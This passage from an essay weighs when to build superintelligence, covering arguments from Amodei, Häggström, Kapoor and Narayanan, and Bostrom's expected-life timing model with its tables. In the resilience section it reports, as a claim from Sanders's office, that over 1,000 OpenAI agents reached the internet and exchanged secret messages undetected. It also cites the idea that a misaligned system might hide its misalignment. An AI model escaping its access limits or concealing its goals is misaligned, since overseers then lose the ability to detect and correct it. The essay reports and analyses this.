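- Make it more likely that the politicians and executives in charge of superintelligence are competent and accountable.
- Build AI tools that help people make decisions and negotiate, so that they are already in use when a crisis comes.
- Remove bureaucratic obstacles that would stop governments from using advanced AI.
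- Begin designing laws for new problems, such as the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space.
- Help more people understand these problems before they have to make decisions about them.

Most of these measures would be useful even if general systems took decades to arrive. They also don't require anyone to stop building AI, so they are easier to agree on than a ban. But they leave open what happens if they aren't finished in time.

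In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains why he would keep building general systems. He argues that if one company stopped, others would soon build the same systems, and that if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He would rather deny those countries advanced chips and use the resulting lead to make AI safer. He also wants laws that make developers disclose more about their models and the risks.

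In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Amodei's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in the present circumstances. Amodei's company earns its money from building AI. That is a reason to want someone else to decide when preparation has fallen too far behind, though it doesn't refute his argument.

Companies have not been good at deciding for themselves whether to wait. Bernie Sanders's Senate office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each promised to halt or delay their work if AI advances faster than their safeguards, but that none has taken meaningful steps to honour the promise.

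In February 2026 Amodei said he was in favour of trying to slow down, provided that other countries did too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had made a similar offer in January. Amodei's position therefore differs from that of *AI 2040* largely on whether China would accept a deal and whether anyone could check that it was complying. If such a deal and the means to check it both became possible, it would be much harder to defend preparing while building instead of slowing down.

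### Release, learn and repair

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on what happens after a system is released. In their November 2026 essay, they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect organisations to adopt AI gradually, which gives people time to notice problems and respond. Nobody can list every harm in advance, so hospitals, banks and governments should get better at containing harm from any source.

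Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that confining powerful AI to a few companies could make society more fragile. If one of those companies leaked its model, everyone else would face a danger they had no practice defending against. Wider access lets defenders find weaknesses too.

The PHP emergency is fairly good evidence for this view, because defenders using AI were the first to build a working attack. A pause on AI would have left the same flaws for someone else to find. But the damage stayed small partly because the attack was difficult, and next time a criminal might find the flaw first.

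Learning from mistakes requires people to notice a mistake and survive it. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that some failures could stay hidden until it is too late, because a misaligned system that understands its situation might conceal its misalignment for as long as it needs to. Mistakes are already hard to notice. According to Sanders's Senate office, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI worked out how to reach the internet in July and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it.

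Even a small chance of an unrecoverable failure adds up. If each new generation of models had a 1% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one such failure over 50 generations would be about 40%. Recovering from smaller accidents would lower that figure only if those accidents taught people how to prevent an unrecoverable one.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that to cause a catastrophe, a model needs power as well as ability, so people should limit what each system is allowed to do. Many smaller failures would then happen within those limits first and give warning. This is a good answer as long as organisations keep the limits in place, but it gets weaker if competition pushes them to let agents do more before anyone knows how those agents fail.

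### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligent system might cure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for someone with a fatal heart condition, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The patient may gain by waiting for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

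In his model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful launch of superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone who always kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. A failed launch would kill everyone at once. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would give people more expected years of life as long as the risk of failure was below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years equals 42 expected years.

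The choice becomes more interesting when safety research can lower the risk first. If the launch happens after *t* years, a person's expected years of life are

40 · (1 − *S*) + 1,400 · *S* · (1 − *P*)

where *S* is the chance of living until the launch, which is e<sup>−*t*/40</sup>, and *P* is the risk that the launch fails. The first term covers life before the launch, and the second covers the long life that follows a success.

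Suppose the risk is 50% today and research cuts it by a tenth of its current value each year. The best time to launch is then after 9.4 years:

| Wait | Chance of living until the launch | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving both | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 50% | 700 |
| 9.4 years | 79% | 19% | 64% | 910 |
| 30 years | 47% | 2% | 46% | 670 |

After 9.4 years, waiting one more year would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of the people still alive would die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch. That loss is also about two percentage points, so waiting longer gains nothing.

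The answer changes a great deal with the starting risk and the speed of progress. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits, among others:

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
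| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A higher starting risk generally justifies a longer wait, but faster progress can shorten or lengthen it. The wait is short when research is very quick, because the danger soon falls far enough to launch, and also when research is very slow, because people die while almost nothing improves. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether people would use a pause to prepare. If they wouldn't, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, even at a 50% risk of killing everyone.

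Many people would reject that advice, and it depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk when choosing between building it now and never building it would fall from 97% to 33%. Giving less weight to the distant future, with a discount rate of 3% a year, also raises the best wait from zero to 29 years when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year.

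Better medicine would also reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom calculates that if age-related decline fell by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would add no more to people's risk of death than a delay of less than ten years would today. He notes that specialised AI could produce this breakthrough, which would strengthen the case for building tools first. But he thinks death rates are unlikely to fall quickly because of the need for clinical trials.

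Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. He favours developing AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely, because researchers can learn much more about a dangerous system once it exists. One company could do this alone if it had a big enough lead, but he estimates the current lead at only a few months. A late pause also requires the developer to contain the system while studying it, which is harder to assume after the July incident at OpenAI.

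People of different ages would choose different launch dates. In the example with a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, the best date is four months away for someone with ten years left to live and 13 years away for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would generally favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and can't wait as long.

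All these figures count only people alive now. Bostrom chose this standard for the paper and says that other factors would matter in an overall judgement. If future generations count too, the main danger of waiting becomes that humanity might die out from another cause first, rather than that individuals die. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that it could then be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

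Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of dying out from other causes, and a successful superintelligence would remove that danger. If the launch risk starts at the same 50% and falls by 10% a year, humanity's chance of survival is highest after a wait of about 38 years, when the launch risk is below 1%. By then, on Bostrom's assumptions, about 60% of the people alive today would have died.
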